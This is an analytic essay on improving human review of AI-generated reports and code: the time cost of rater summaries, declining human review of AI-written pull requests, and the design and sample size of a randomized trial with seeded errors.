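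An organisation could also remove some of the temptation to use a chatbot by asking for five keywords, since typing them takes about as long as consulting one. It should also avoid grading what raters write, although this conflicts with the evidence that reviewers may work more carefully when somebody will read their reasons. As a compromise, a colleague could read the summary next to the verdict and ask about anything that doesn't fit, without scoring the summary.

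Some raters may do better with an AI system's help, in which case it matters when they see it. In *PrivacyAlign*, annotators had to submit their own labels and explanation before seeing an AI analysis of the two responses they were comparing, and could then revise their answers. Raters could likewise write their own summary before seeing a model's.

### What the summaries cost

In the invented batch, the rater understands half of the 100 outputs poorly. Rereading a randomly chosen output catches 0.04 additional errors on average, and rereading a poorly understood one catches 0.08. If summaries led the rater to reread only poorly understood outputs, they would therefore save 25 rereads.

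If a reread takes 15 minutes, that is 375 minutes over the whole batch, so the summaries save time only if each takes less than 3.75 minutes.

That limit assumes perfect choices, and it changes a good deal with the other assumptions:

| Situation | Most time a summary may take |
| --- | --- |
| Perfect choices, compared with random ones | 3.75 minutes |
| Three quarters of the choices correct, compared with random ones | Just under 2 minutes |
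| Perfect choices, compared with a rater who gets 60% right without summaries | 2.5 minutes |
| Perfect choices when only 20 of the 100 outputs are poorly understood, and the rater rereads those 20 | 12 minutes |

The third row is a fairer comparison than the first, because readers' unaided judgments are slightly better than chance. The last row shows where summaries could help most. If raters understand most outputs well, those who reread at random spend most of that time on outputs they already understand, so it is more useful to identify the few they don't understand well.

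Writing three sentences and giving a set of ratings would probably take three or four minutes, which is at or above the limit in the first three rows. Writing five keywords might take one minute. The limit also rises in proportion to the time a reread takes, so written summaries make more sense for long reports than for short answers. The wait wastes no time as long as the rater has other work to do.

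Few organisations have minutes to spare. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose management wanted to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting it. By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

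The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Requiring a summary for every approval would run against this trend, and reviewers would probably respond with hurried keywords or text from a chatbot.

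It isn't clear that reviewing less harmed the company. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and automated reviews had expanded to cover 84% of pull requests. But He and colleagues point out that many defects don't lead to a reversal. Their results are a reason to require summaries only where a missed error would be expensive, such as in a report that will decide a large purchase.

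### A trial to test the procedure

To find out whether summaries improve verdicts, researchers could give raters AI reports with seeded errors and randomly assign the raters to five arms:

| Arm | What the raters do |
| --- | --- |
| No task | Read the reports and give verdicts |
| Immediate summary | Summarize each report from memory right after reading it |
| Delayed summary | Summarize the reports from memory after reading a whole batch |
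| Self-explanation | Explain each paragraph to themselves while reading |
| Equal extra time | Do no task, but get as many extra minutes per report as the delayed summarizers used |

Each rater would read 20 reports of about four pages each, in batches of five, and give all five verdicts at the end of each batch. This would keep the time between reading and verdict similar in every arm, including the delayed-summary arm.

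Half of the raters in each arm could reopen the reports for a fixed number of minutes per batch before giving their verdicts. The other half would judge from memory, which is unrealistic but would show whether summaries have any effect besides guiding rereading. Raters given equal extra time would spend it rereading if they could reopen the reports, and on their first reading if they could not.

Ten of each rater's 20 reports would contain one seeded error. The researchers would prepare a sound and a flawed version of every report and choose at random which one a rater sees, so that easy and hard topics are spread evenly. Specialists would have to check the sound versions first, because otherwise a rater who found a genuine mistake in one would be counted as raising a false alarm.

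Most of the errors should be ones that a reader can find by connecting different parts of the report, as in the bus example. A few should require an outside fact. Raters shouldn't find these errors more easily by knowing what they haven't understood, so if the summary arms did better on them too, it would probably be because having to write something made raters more careful.

There would be four outcomes:

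- Errors caught, counting only cases where the rater identifies the error, since rejecting a flawed report for a wrong reason is luck.
- False alarms, the share of sound reports that raters reject.
- Bias, the number of inference questions a rater expects to answer correctly minus the number they do. The quiz would cover a few of the sound reports and come after the verdicts, so that it can't affect them.
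- Minutes of work per report, including the writing but not the wait.

Several results would be easy to interpret:

| Result | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Delayed summaries beat no task but not equal extra time | The benefit comes from the time |
| Immediate and delayed summaries help equally | The benefit comes from writing or from being answerable, and the delay is unnecessary |
| Delayed summaries help only when raters can reread | Summaries work by showing raters where to look again |
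| Errors caught and false alarms rise together | Raters have become more suspicious, and perhaps no better at telling good reports from bad |

### How many raters the trial needs

In the invented batch, the rater caught 8 of 20 errors without rereading and 10 of 20 with perfectly chosen rereads. Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of that size, 40% against 50%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of seeded-error judgments in each arm is

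n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 - 0.4)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80%. The formula treats all judgments as independent, but ten of them come from each rater, and a careful rater will tend to do well on all ten. The intraclass correlation measures how much judgments by the same person resemble each other, from 0 (no more than those of strangers) to 1 (identical). If it is .05, the trial needs more judgments by a factor of

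1 + (10 - 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

This gives about 560 judgments per arm, or 56 raters. The correlation of .05 is a guess. If it were .15, each arm would need about 90 raters.

Five arms with 56 raters each come to 280 people. But if only half of them can reread, and summaries help only those who can, the average benefit in a summary arm will be half what it is among raters who can reread, and easy to miss. Putting 56 raters in every combination of arm and rereading condition would take 560 people. A smaller version would keep the judge-from-memory condition only for the no-task and delayed-summary arms, which makes seven groups and 392 people.

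A trial with 56 raters per arm could show that summaries are much better than doing nothing, but it would probably not settle the most important question, whether they are better than the same amount of rereading. In the invented batch, 25 randomly chosen rereads raised the share of errors caught to 45%, and 25 perfectly chosen ones raised it only to 50%. Detecting that difference takes about 2,270 judgments per arm, or 227 raters, and the real difference would probably be smaller because real summaries won't lead to perfect choices.

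If raters had a model write their summaries, the difference would be even harder to detect. Simulations in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* suggest that if about 9% of participants outsource their answers unnoticed, researchers may need up to 30% more people. For the basic comparison, that would mean about 73 raters per arm. Recording keystrokes or having raters work in a supervised room may cost less than recruiting the extra raters.
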